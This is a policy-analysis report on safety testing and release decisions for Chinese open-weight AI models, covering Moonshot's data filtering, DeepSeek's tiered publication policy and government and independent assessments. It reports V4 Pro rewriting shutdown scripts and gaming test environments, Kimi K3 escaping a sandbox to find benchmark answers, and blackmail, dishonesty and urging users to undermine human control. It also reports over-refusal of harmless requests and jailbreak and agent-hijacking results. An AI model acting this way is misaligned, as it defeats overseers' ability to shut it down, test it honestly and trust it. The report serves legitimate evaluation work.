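Moonshot tested Kimi K2 with an automated red-teaming tool that generates harmful requests and disguises them, for instance by encoding the text or escalating gradually over a conversation. It published the results, along with scores for DeepSeek and Qwen models, within weeks of releasing the weights. Moonshot reported its tests far sooner than DeepSeek did, although of the two, only DeepSeek had signed the December 2024 pledge.

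Moonshot released Kimi K3's technical report on the same day as the weights, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). Outsiders therefore could not comment on the report in time to change the release, though they did have the UK AISI and CAISI assessment.

With so few developers, it is hard to measure how much the promises mattered. But whether a company had signed a commitment did not reliably predict what it would publish on release day, and the same company could do better or worse from one model to the next.

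### How Moonshot removed hacking data from K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI built K3.1 Pro by giving Kimi K3 much more training, mainly reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. As this training scaled up, the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Maier explains that Moonshot traced the improvement to security tasks in the reinforcement learning and to security material in the general data for mid-training, a stage between a model's initial training and its final refinement.

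Before training the version it would publish, Moonshot removed the security data from both stages but kept ordinary programming tasks. Antipov (2026) recounts in *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* that Moonshot also trained a version the same way, but with that data left in, to measure the effect. Developers rarely publish a comparison like this. OpenAI filtered the biology data for gpt-oss but could compare the result only with a different model.

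The test, xdev-bench-hard, uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, the Node.js programming platform and the Exim mail server. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It then has to write an exploit that runs code of its choice inside an isolated environment, with the software's usual defences switched on, and retrieve hidden text as proof. The model succeeds if any of three attempts works.

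| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the data removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as published | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

Moonshot says it aims to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been available for at least three months. It also argues that open-weight models help organisations check their own software, particularly older systems that rarely get a security review.

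This was a real precaution, since Moonshot gave up measurable performance in a skill that customers value. It may not have been entirely voluntary, because China had proposed its export controls about a week before the announcement. But Moonshot probably decided before the draft was public, because it had to remove the data before training the model. Constantin notes that K3 had also attracted criticism in August, after it escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

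### How much the removal achieved

With the removal, Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's gain over K3 by about a sixth, from 57.2 points to 47.7. K3.1 Pro still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3.

The same result looks better as a failure rate, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%. But an attacker can compensate for some of this by trying again. Suppose that all the tasks were equally hard and each attempt independent. A model that fails a task with probability q on each attempt fails all three attempts with probability q³:

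Without the removal: q³ = 0.095, so q ≈ 0.46

As published: q³ = 0.19, so q ≈ 0.57

The published model would then need between four and five attempts to do as well as the other version did in three. This is only a rough illustration, because real tasks vary in difficulty, and if the removal made some of them impossible for the model, more attempts wouldn't help. Moonshot could settle this by publishing the scores for more attempts.

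A stronger argument for the removal is the comparison with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose weights were already public. On Moonshot's test, the unfiltered K3.1 Pro would have scored higher than DeepSeek's model, while the published version scored slightly lower. By that measure, Moonshot avoided raising the level of hacking ability available in open weights. But K3.1 Pro scored higher than V4.1 Flash on Artificial Analysis's index of hacking ability, and if that index is the better guide, the release did raise the level, even after the removal.

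Outsiders can't easily decide between the two measures, because xdev-bench-hard is Moonshot's private test. They can't check whether the tasks are representative, or whether Moonshot gave DeepSeek's model a fair trial. K3.1 Pro's 81% score also doesn't measure how much of the world's software it could break into. Antipov points out that the model received a hint and the vulnerable code, and had no strict limit on time or on how much it could write. An attacker would usually have to find the flaw first.

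#### The missing fine-tuning test

More seriously, Moonshot did not say whether further training would restore the lost ability. Anyone with the weights can train the model on security material, and Antipov notes that it is unknown how hard this would be. Moonshot already had the removed data, the test, and an unfiltered version for comparison, so it could have trained the published model on some of that data and reported how quickly its score rose from 81% towards the unfiltered version's 90.5%.

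K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion parameters at a time. A lone criminal would probably find the hardware needed to retrain it a bigger obstacle than the missing data, but a state or a large company would not.

### What other research says about removing data

The best published evidence for this method is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions. They filtered documents related to biological threats out of the training data, then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation required, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

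They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens, far more than models with defences added after training. An attacker with enough data and computing power could presumably train them further, but this would take much more effort than removing a model's refusals.

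The result is encouraging for Moonshot's general approach, but it may not carry over to K3.1 Pro, mainly because Moonshot began filtering later. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the start, so their models never learned the material. Moonshot started from Kimi K3 and filtered only later stages, which could not remove what K3 had already learned. K3 solved a third of the exploit tasks before any of the new training began. Further training may build on that knowledge much faster than it could teach the subject from nothing.

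Hacking knowledge is also harder to filter out of training data than knowledge of biological weapons, because attackers' and defenders' knowledge overlaps. Moonshot deliberately kept ordinary debugging tasks. It also found that hacking ability rose as a by-product of general training, which suggests that much of the skill comes from data no coding company would want to remove.

*Deep Ignorance* found that the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. K3.1 Pro can read up to a million tokens at once, enough for many technical articles on exploiting a particular program.

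## How does DeepSeek now decide whether to publish weights?

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek posted its 12-page *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*, which explains for the first time when the company would keep a model's weights private. Under the policy, DeepSeek compares each new model with the best open-weight and closed models in four risk areas. The better the new model does, the more conditions it must meet before DeepSeek can publish the weights.

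The document disappeared from DeepSeek's website the next day, although 观察者网 found that social media users had saved copies. It is unclear whether DeepSeek dropped the policy, was revising it or removed the file for some other reason.

### Why DeepSeek wants to keep publishing weights

DeepSeek opens the document by committing to open weights. According to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, DeepSeek argues that open weights speed up research and economic innovation and let outsiders check how a model behaves. Organisations that run a model themselves can also keep their data under local control, build their own defences and avoid depending on a single provider.

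DeepSeek also expects open weights to help defenders, who can run a model on their own machines and build new safety tools with it. For example, Hugging Face used a Z.AI model when it was broken into in July.

These are good reasons to publish most models, but they don't show that any particular model is safe to publish. DeepSeek therefore chooses between a hosted service and open weights separately for each model.

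### What DeepSeek tests

The policy covers four risk areas:

- Hacking: whether the model could carry out large-scale cyberattacks.
- Chemical and biological weapons: whether it would make any stage easier, from designing a weapon to obtaining and using it.
- Harmful manipulation: whether it could persuade or deceive large numbers of people, or a few people who make important decisions.
- Loss of control: whether people could become unable to reliably steer, change or shut down the model. This includes models that copy or improve themselves, seek power, or resist changes to their goals.

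In each area, DeepSeek's evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The second question matters because a model may be able to deceive people without tending to do so, as 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

A model's tendency to behave well is weak protection against deliberate misuse if its weights are open, because an attacker can change that tendency by fine-tuning. It is more useful for judging the risk of loss of control, where a model could cause harm even if nobody wanted it to.

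A model needs separate approvals to run on DeepSeek's hosted service and to have its weights published, according to ChinaTechNews's *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI, It's Just Making Its Smartest Future Models* (2026). Before publishing any weights, DeepSeek must test the model in all four areas with the service guardrails switched off.

Published accounts of the policy don't mention removing the model's trained refusals as well, or running a worst-case fine-tuning test like OpenAI's.

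### The three tiers

DeepSeek compares the new model with the strongest open-weight models and the leading closed models. It assigns the model a separate tier in each risk area and ignores overall rankings, because a model with mediocre average scores could still be the best at hacking.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety evaluation, including the test without guardrails |
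| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, the test without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Red-line analysis that finds a safety margin, an internal record of that margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

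A red-line analysis assesses how close the model's remaining risk comes to a level that DeepSeek considers intolerable. DeepSeek bases its five red lines on the framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The analysis covers where the model would run, who or what might cause harm, and which abilities would make the harm possible.

DeepSeek's evaluators must also estimate how severe and how likely each harm is, and explain their uncertainty. They record both the risk the release would add and its contribution to cumulative risk. The second estimate is valuable because a series of releases could together create a serious danger even if each one added little.

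For L2 models, DeepSeek says it will prefer safeguards that keep working after release. This would favour removing dangerous training data over adding a filter to the hosted service. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports.

DeepSeek also plans to use its licence and terms of use to prohibit the harms that the policy covers. But it releases most of its weights under the MIT licence, whose standard text doesn't restrict what people may use the software for. Separate terms could add such restrictions, though they would be hard to enforce against someone running the model privately.

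### Who decides, and what the public learns

DeepSeek's AI ethics committee oversees the policy and must approve any publication of L2 or L3 weights. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, who come from the company's management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts when it considers this necessary.

The committee also reviews major changes to the policy and receives reports on risk assessments and serious incidents. DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate a model to be independent of those that manage its release. This separation is sensible, but the committee itself includes people from the product and operations teams, who may have reasons to want a release to go ahead.

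DeepSeek promises to publish a model card with every general-purpose model. According to 程, it must include:

- The model's name, version, release date and provider.
- Its architecture, size, context length (how much it can read at once), and the kinds of input and output it handles.
- How people can get the model, and the licence terms.
- Its intended uses and known limitations.
- A description of the training data and how DeepSeek treated personal information in it.
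- A statement confirming that DeepSeek evaluated the model under the policy. This must list the risk areas covered, summarise the results (including any from outside evaluators), and give the reasons for the release decision.

If DeepSeek follows these rules, readers will get far more safety information on release day than they did with R1. The required reasons could be the most useful part, because developers seldom explain how test results led to a decision. But the card has to include only a summary, which could omit the scores or the human baselines needed to judge them.

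### What Concordia AI found in V4 Pro

DeepSeek had already commissioned an outside assessment of one of its models. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) came out in late November, about a week before the policy. DeepSeek had published the model's weights in August, so outsiders could not use the report to argue for a delay.

DeepSeek agreed to the fee in advance, and the fee did not depend on the results. Concordia designed and ran the tests and interpreted the findings. DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto them. These terms gave Concordia more control than METR had when it reviewed OpenAI's work on gpt-oss.

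Concordia tested V4 Pro 0813 only through an API, without examining or changing the weights. It ran tests with and without extra guardrails and used deliberate attacks as well as standard benchmarks. It also checked whether the model might have seen the test questions in training and whether refusals had hidden its abilities.

The comparison models were V4 Pro's April version, Z.AI's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol. Concordia concluded that V4 Pro 0813 was below both the best open-weight and the best closed models in all five areas it examined:

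| Area | Main finding |
|---|---|
| Hacking | Helps users find and exploit software flaws, but cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
| Biology | Beats human baselines on some tests, and may help with laboratory troubleshooting and interpreting DNA and protein sequences |
| Chemistry | Knows a lot, but is not the strongest model tested |
| Harmful manipulation | Its covert attempts are easier to spot than the April version's. It avoids harmful persuasion more often than that version, but less often than the other models |
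| Loss of control | Has limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long periods |

The biology finding is the most worrying of these. OpenAI treated laboratory troubleshooting as a bottleneck when it judged gpt-oss safe enough to release, so a model that helps with troubleshooting could matter even if other models are better at it.

#### The shutdown test

V4 Pro 0813 rewrote scripts designed to shut it down in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. The 40% figure is more relevant to people who download the weights.

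In ordinary use, the model's rate of shutdown resistance could be higher or lower than 40%. Concordia found that the model often recognised some well-known tests as tests, including the one for shutdown resistance, and advised readers to interpret those results cautiously. A model might behave better when it recognises a test, or it might treat the shutdown script as an obstacle in a puzzle.

Concordia AI also noticed that the model sometimes tried to avoid solving problems normally by searching for the answer or exploiting weaknesses in the test environment. Concordia found few exact shortcuts but considered the tendency worth watching. Such behavior might distort ability scores and is undesirable in a model that works with real software.

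#### What the missing guardrails cost

When Concordia attacked V4 Pro 0813 with jailbreaks that adapted to its responses, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Adding guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. With the guardrails on, the model was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models in the study.

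This supports DeepSeek's decision to require tests without guardrails, since testing only the hosted service would have made the weights look much safer than they were. In May, *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) had already described V4 Pro's built-in safeguards as brittle.

Concordia's tests through the API don't show how much more dangerous V4 Pro would become after harmful fine-tuning. Concordia also helped write the framework that DeepSeek takes its red lines from, so a second assessment by a group that had no part in the policy would be useful.

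### Placing two models in the tiers

DeepSeek has not said which tier V4 Pro 0813 would fall into, but Concordia's findings allow a rough illustration. Concordia placed the model below the best open-weight models in hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek counts biology and chemistry as one area, so the model would be L1 in all four of DeepSeek's areas.

Concordia compared the model with only two open-weight models from other developers. This hardly affects the result, because a model is L1 in an area if even one open-weight rival that people could already download is stronger there. Kimi K3's weights, for example, had been public since July.

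As an L1 model, V4 Pro 0813 would not need a red-line analysis or the committee's approval, but it would still need the standard evaluation, where the shutdown and jailbreak results ought to count against it. Its poor resistance to attack wouldn't move it to a higher tier, because the tiers depend on how its abilities compare with those of other models. Concordia AI warns that a less capable model is not necessarily safer to deploy.

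Suppose DeepSeek builds a successor that beats the best open-weight model only at hacking. The scores below are invented, and a higher score means a more dangerous ability.

| Risk area | Successor | Best open-weight model | Leading closed model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 70 | 64 | 85 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological weapons | 55 | 62 | 75 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 40 | 50 | 60 | L1 |
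| Loss of control | 30 | 35 | 50 | L1 |

Under DeepSeek's rule, the successor is L2 in hacking. A rule based on averages would pass it as L1, because its average score is about 49, below the best open-weight model's 53. Publishing the weights would also release the hacking ability they contain, so the whole release would need the red-line analysis, the stricter safeguards and the committee's approval. If the hacking score rose to 85, the model would be L3 in that area, and DeepSeek could publish the weights only if it also found a safety margin.

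DeepSeek may already have released a model like this. V4.1 Flash scored well above Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis's index of hacking ability. It would probably have been classified as L2 under the new policy, unless a stronger open-weight model was already available when DeepSeek published V4.1 Flash.

### How much discretion DeepSeek keeps

The policy has no fixed numerical thresholds and relies on expert judgement, as ChinaTechNews points out. DeepSeek can therefore influence a model's tier by choosing which tests to use. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored slightly below V4.1 Flash on Moonshot's exploit test but above it on Artificial Analysis's index. If V4.1 Flash had been the strongest open-weight model at the time, K3.1 Pro would have been L1 based on the exploit test and L2 based on the index.

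For L3 models, DeepSeek must record the safety margin internally, but it doesn't promise to publish the analysis. The public document only summarizes an internal framework, so DeepSeek may have more precise unpublished rules. Readers can't check how close a model came to the limit, as with gpt-oss, whose biology thresholds OpenAI kept private.

The committee's independence is also limited. All its regular members work for DeepSeek, and the company decides whether to invite outside experts. 刘 doubts that AI companies will enforce their own rules strictly when safety conflicts with commercial interests. That conflict would be strongest for an L3 model, since a company would gain the most attention from publishing weights that match the best closed models.

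The L3 rule might rarely apply, however, because open-weight models have usually trailed the best closed ones. While that gap lasts, DeepSeek would handle its strongest models mainly under the L2 rules, which require a red-line analysis but don't explicitly require L3's safety margin.

As of 5 December, DeepSeek had not announced any release decided under the policy. Its next general-purpose model should come with a card that confirms the evaluation was done and gives the reasons for release. If the card is missing, DeepSeek will have either abandoned the policy or broken it.

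## What did outsiders find when they tested the models themselves?

American and British government testers found that leading Chinese open-weight models trailed the best American closed models by several months, and that the Chinese models' built-in safeguards did little to stop people from using them for hacking. Developers' own results were usually more favourable where they could be compared, but developers had often published nothing on hacking or safeguards. Most of the government results were published after the weights were released. No government tester reported retraining a Chinese model to make it more dangerous.

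CAISI has published most of the government tests of Chinese models. President Trump's July 2025 AI Action Plan directs it to publish such tests. Just Security counted five reports by August 2026.

| Model | Weights published | CAISI's results published | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | Eight months after |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | Five weeks after |
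| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | Within about a month |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | A month after |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 23 July 2026, with UK AISI | Four days before |

CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders were indecisive, according to the Just Security article, whose author led AI diplomacy at the State Department at the time. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published it nine days later.

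### DeepSeek's 2025 models and Kimi K2 Thinking

In its September 2025 report, CAISI used 19 tests to compare three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 from May, and V3.1) with four American models, including GPT-5 and the open-weight gpt-oss. The best American model solved over 20% more of the hacking and software tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

The differences in security were larger. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, the updated R1 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read. Agents built on the updated R1 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on the leading American models. In simulations, the hijacked R1 agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords.

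DeepSeek's own evaluation, published in *Nature* 13 days before CAISI's, had already acknowledged that jailbreaks could get dangerous content out of R1. Both evaluations report this weakness, but they give different impressions of how serious it was, partly because DeepSeek compared R1 with GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, while CAISI used newer ones. DeepSeek's evaluation did not cover agent hijacking, which mainly endangers people who use the model for legitimate work and so is weak evidence of what a criminal could do with the weights.

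CAISI's next report, on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, gave no results for safeguards, so it doesn't show whether the model would refuse to help an attacker. CAISI measured general ability, hacking and political censorship. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5% on one hacking test, where gpt-oss scored 42.2%, and 40.0% on another, where gpt-oss scored 49.5%. Its answers agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, compared with 7% in English.

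### How far behind was DeepSeek V4 Pro?

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own figures showed it about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, but CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

To combine tests of varying difficulty, CAISI used a method that psychologists developed for exams. It gives each model an ability score θ and each task a difficulty score δ, and estimates the chance that the model solves the task as:

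P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI converts the ability scores to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

The results for individual tests help explain why DeepSeek and CAISI reached different conclusions:

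| Test | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (public science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public software repairs) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (CAISI's private programming test) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32%, estimated from a sample | 46% | 71% |

V4 Pro nearly matched Opus 4.6 on the public science questions, and CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own score on them. The model fell well behind on tests that DeepSeek had not reported. DeepSeek may have chosen tests that suited its model, or some of the public questions may have been in the model's training data. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, which makes its estimate more credible.

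The eight-month lag is an average over five fields, and the lag in a dangerous field can be shorter. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports that on 70 short hacking tasks, V4 Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier. On a long simulated attack, V4 Pro did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier.

CAISI's report on V4 Pro did not cover safeguards either. On 11 May, Struppek and colleagues reported overcoming the model's safeguards in 98% to 100% of attempts in every dangerous field they tested. Concordia's later assessment, which DeepSeek commissioned, also found the safeguards weak under attack.

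### GLM-5.2's selective refusals

Z.AI's GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is the most detailed of its recent reports on Chinese models and the most useful on safeguards.

The model refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests CAISI gave it, even when CAISI used public jailbreaks. CAISI then asked it to write working attacks on software flaws in ten tasks without openly malicious framing, and it never refused, even over as many as 300 messages. A developer that tested only the malicious requests would have concluded that the refusals worked well, even though an attacker could avoid them by not stating a malicious purpose.

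GLM-5.2 did better in other respects. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it, and it withstood CAISI's custom attacks for longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as the American closed ones. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI scored the answers for detail, not correctness, so the result doesn't show how much the model would help someone make a weapon.

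Z.AI had published no results on hacking, hijacking or safeguards for CAISI to compare. The company had claimed that GLM-5.2 coded at a level between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight coding model, but the model scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private programming test.

CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, as an attacker might, but it did not remove the model's refusals. It describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

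CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. UK AISI reached the same result with its own short tasks, but found a gap of nearly seven months on longer attacks. In 2025, UK AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months. Defenders therefore had less time to prepare before attackers could download models with similar abilities.

The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated attack cost $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus, although extra attempts wouldn't help much if the model always got stuck at the same step.

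### The assessment of Kimi K3

The British and American bodies tested Kimi K3 together during its first week as a hosted service. Their report of 23 July 2026 is the only one in the table published before the model's weights. It was UK AISI's first separate assessment of a Chinese model, according to Just Security.

The main test was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. In each task, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful attack it can. It can earn credit for up to 16 achievements. The most serious is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

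The second test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. TechInformed describes a 32-step attack that begins with scouting the network and includes stealing passwords, moving between machines and tampering with the company's software. The attack ends with data theft, and a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
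|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on the network | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks by K3 and the two best closed models | 1 of 10 | – | 6 and 7 of 10 |

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 was significantly below the best closed models, but that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks without human help if someone told it to and gave it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or carry out attacks.

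#### How much the scores prove

K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution in any of the 41 tasks, but this provides limited reassurance. If the tasks were a random sample, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7%. V8 is also a particularly well-defended target. K3 solved a third of the tasks on Moonshot's own exploit test, where it had hints and three attempts per task, so it could evidently take over some real software.

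The single complete network attack is also hard to interpret, because with one success in ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate were 10% and the attempts were independent, an attacker would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once in seven tries.

UK AISI and CAISI called their findings preliminary and stated several limits:

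- K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability, based on ExploitBench alone, was less certain than those for other models.
- The simulated network had no active defenders, did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, and contained a deliberate route for the attack.
- They switched off the filters around the American closed models to measure their full ability, so ordinary users of those models would get less help.

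The comparison also depends on which American models count as leading, and the assessment doesn't name the models behind the 76.2% average. In CAISI's GLM-5.2 report, published six days earlier, Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%, which puts K3 only about six to nine points behind two strong closed models. This comparison is rough, because GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in the earlier report and 24.4% in the later one, and CAISI doesn't explain the difference.

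#### What Moonshot did with the findings

It is unclear whether Moonshot cooperated. The assessment mentions no help from the company, and the restricted set of tests suggests the testers did not have the weights. Moonshot does not appear to have replied publicly to the findings.

Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, as promised, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Neither government body had publicly asked it to wait, and the company announced no changes in response to the assessment.

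UK AISI said in July that it would run its full set of hacking tests on K3 once the weights were released. By late November, it had not listed any such test among its publications, so the best public evidence from governments about K3 still comes from a week of restricted access to the hosted version.

### Independent tests of Moonshot's models

Outside researchers were quicker to examine K3's weights. On 10 August, two weeks after the release, *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared the model on Moonshot's service with the published weights running on another company's servers. It covers behaviour that the government assessment left out, such as honesty and willingness to blackmail.

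| Behaviour | Moonshot's service, filter on, reasoning on | Published weights, no filter, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted blackmail in a fictional office | 4% | 22–26% |
| Honest answers under pressure | 94% | 51% |
| Tried to persuade users to undermine human control | 7% | 95% |
| Refused harmless requests | 70% | 4% |

Moonshot's filter seems to have blocked many harmless requests before they reached the model, so tests of the hosted service would have been a poor guide to how the weights behave. But Agarwal changed both the filter and the model's step-by-step reasoning at once, so the audit can't separate their effects. It is also one person's self-published work, and K3 usually detected that it was being tested. On 6 August, Agarwal asked Moonshot for a reply and had not received one when the audit came out.

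Agarwal also cites an earlier independent safety evaluation of a Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5, which Yong, Mahajan and colleagues published in April 2026.

In August the security company Frontier Security reported that K3 had got out of a test environment that UK AISI had developed and reached information it was not supposed to have. Frontier Security warned that other strong models with similar access could probably do the same, so the incident may reveal as much about the test environment as about K3. Moonshot did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters, according to The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment, researchers say*.

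Outside researchers tested Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards within days of the release of its weights. On 9 November, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) reported in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests but with up to 99.4% once they bypassed its safeguards. According to ChinaTechNews, Moonshot's main published safety result for K3.1 Pro was about hacking ability, which the company had tried to limit by removing training data. The two tests measure different things, but together they suggest that removing the data was a more important precaution than the model's refusals.

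### Political interest in the results

CAISI's choice of models reflects American policy, and officials have used its findings to promote American AI. When the DeepSeek report came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The jailbreak and hijacking results support some caution, but DeepSeek's models are not dangerous just because they were weaker or more expensive. A company running the weights on its own servers also doesn't have to send its data to China, as Just Security acknowledges in an article arguing for restrictions.

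On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a report comparing the spread of Chinese models to the spread of Huawei network equipment, which Congress later had to pay to replace. Its first recommendation is to build an American alternative. Safety concerns are hard to separate from commercial rivalry in such a report.

There are good reasons to trust CAISI's measurements more than the speeches about them. UK AISI independently reached a similar estimate of GLM-5.2's hacking ability, and anyone with enough computing power can download the weights and repeat the public tests. CAISI has also published findings that complicate the view that Chinese models are dangerous, such as GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, presented the K3 assessment as a challenge to Washington's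 anxiety about Chinese models.

In a separate accusation, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had built K3 partly by distillation, meaning that it trained K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable model. China's Commerce Ministry rejected this and argued that distillation was common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The Decoder makes the plausible but unproven suggestion that distillation could have left K3 weaker at hacking than at other tasks, since Anthropic's filters block most answers about advanced attacks.

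In July 2025 CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, also rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It put one in its "controllable" risk category, three in low and nine in medium, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The other two were presumably rated higher. CAICT didn't name most of the models, so customers can't tell which to avoid, and outsiders can't compare its ratings with CAISI's.

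### Evidence of misuse

People have misused open-weight models, but the public evidence of serious harm is much stronger for images than for hacking or weapons. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, reported that users of one dark-web forum had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in a month. It assessed about 11,000 of them and judged nearly 3,000 to be criminal. Offenders were running freely available image models on their own computers, where no company could detect or stop them.

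The clearest case of hackers using an open-weight model dates from July 2025, when Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, found malware that sent requests to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder and ran the commands the model generated. CERT-UA linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a Russian military intelligence group. The malware contained the requests, which is strong evidence that the attackers used the model. But the commands only collected files and system information, which skilled hackers could have done without AI. The malware also reached the model through Hugging Face's hosted service, so a company could have cut off access.

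In August 2025, three weeks after OpenAI published gpt-oss, the security company ESET raised a false alarm when it announced that it had found ransomware that used the smaller gpt-oss model to write its attack code. Researchers at New York University had made the ransomware as an experiment, and there was no sign that anyone had used it against a real victim. The experiment showed that attackers could build such software around a model running on their own machine.

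Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta said this broke its rules, but it had no practical way to enforce them. The adaptation is well documented because the researchers described it in a published paper, though it is unclear whether the army ever used the adapted model.

None of these cases involves a biological or chemical weapon, and UK AISI warns of lasting misuse risk from open weights without describing an actual attack. The lack of known cases is only modestly reassuring, because investigators usually don't learn that someone misused downloaded weights unless they recover the software or the offender publishes the results. Companies that host closed models, by contrast, can find misuse in their own records and report it.

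## How do independent scorecards rate open-weight developers?

Several outside groups grade AI developers as companies, mostly using what the developers publish about themselves. The best known of these scorecards is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). In the July 2026 edition, reviewers judged three companies on an open-weight model. Z.ai got a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral each got an F. OpenAI, Google and Meta got higher grades, but these were based on closed models, so they are a poor guide to how the three companies test their open-weight models.

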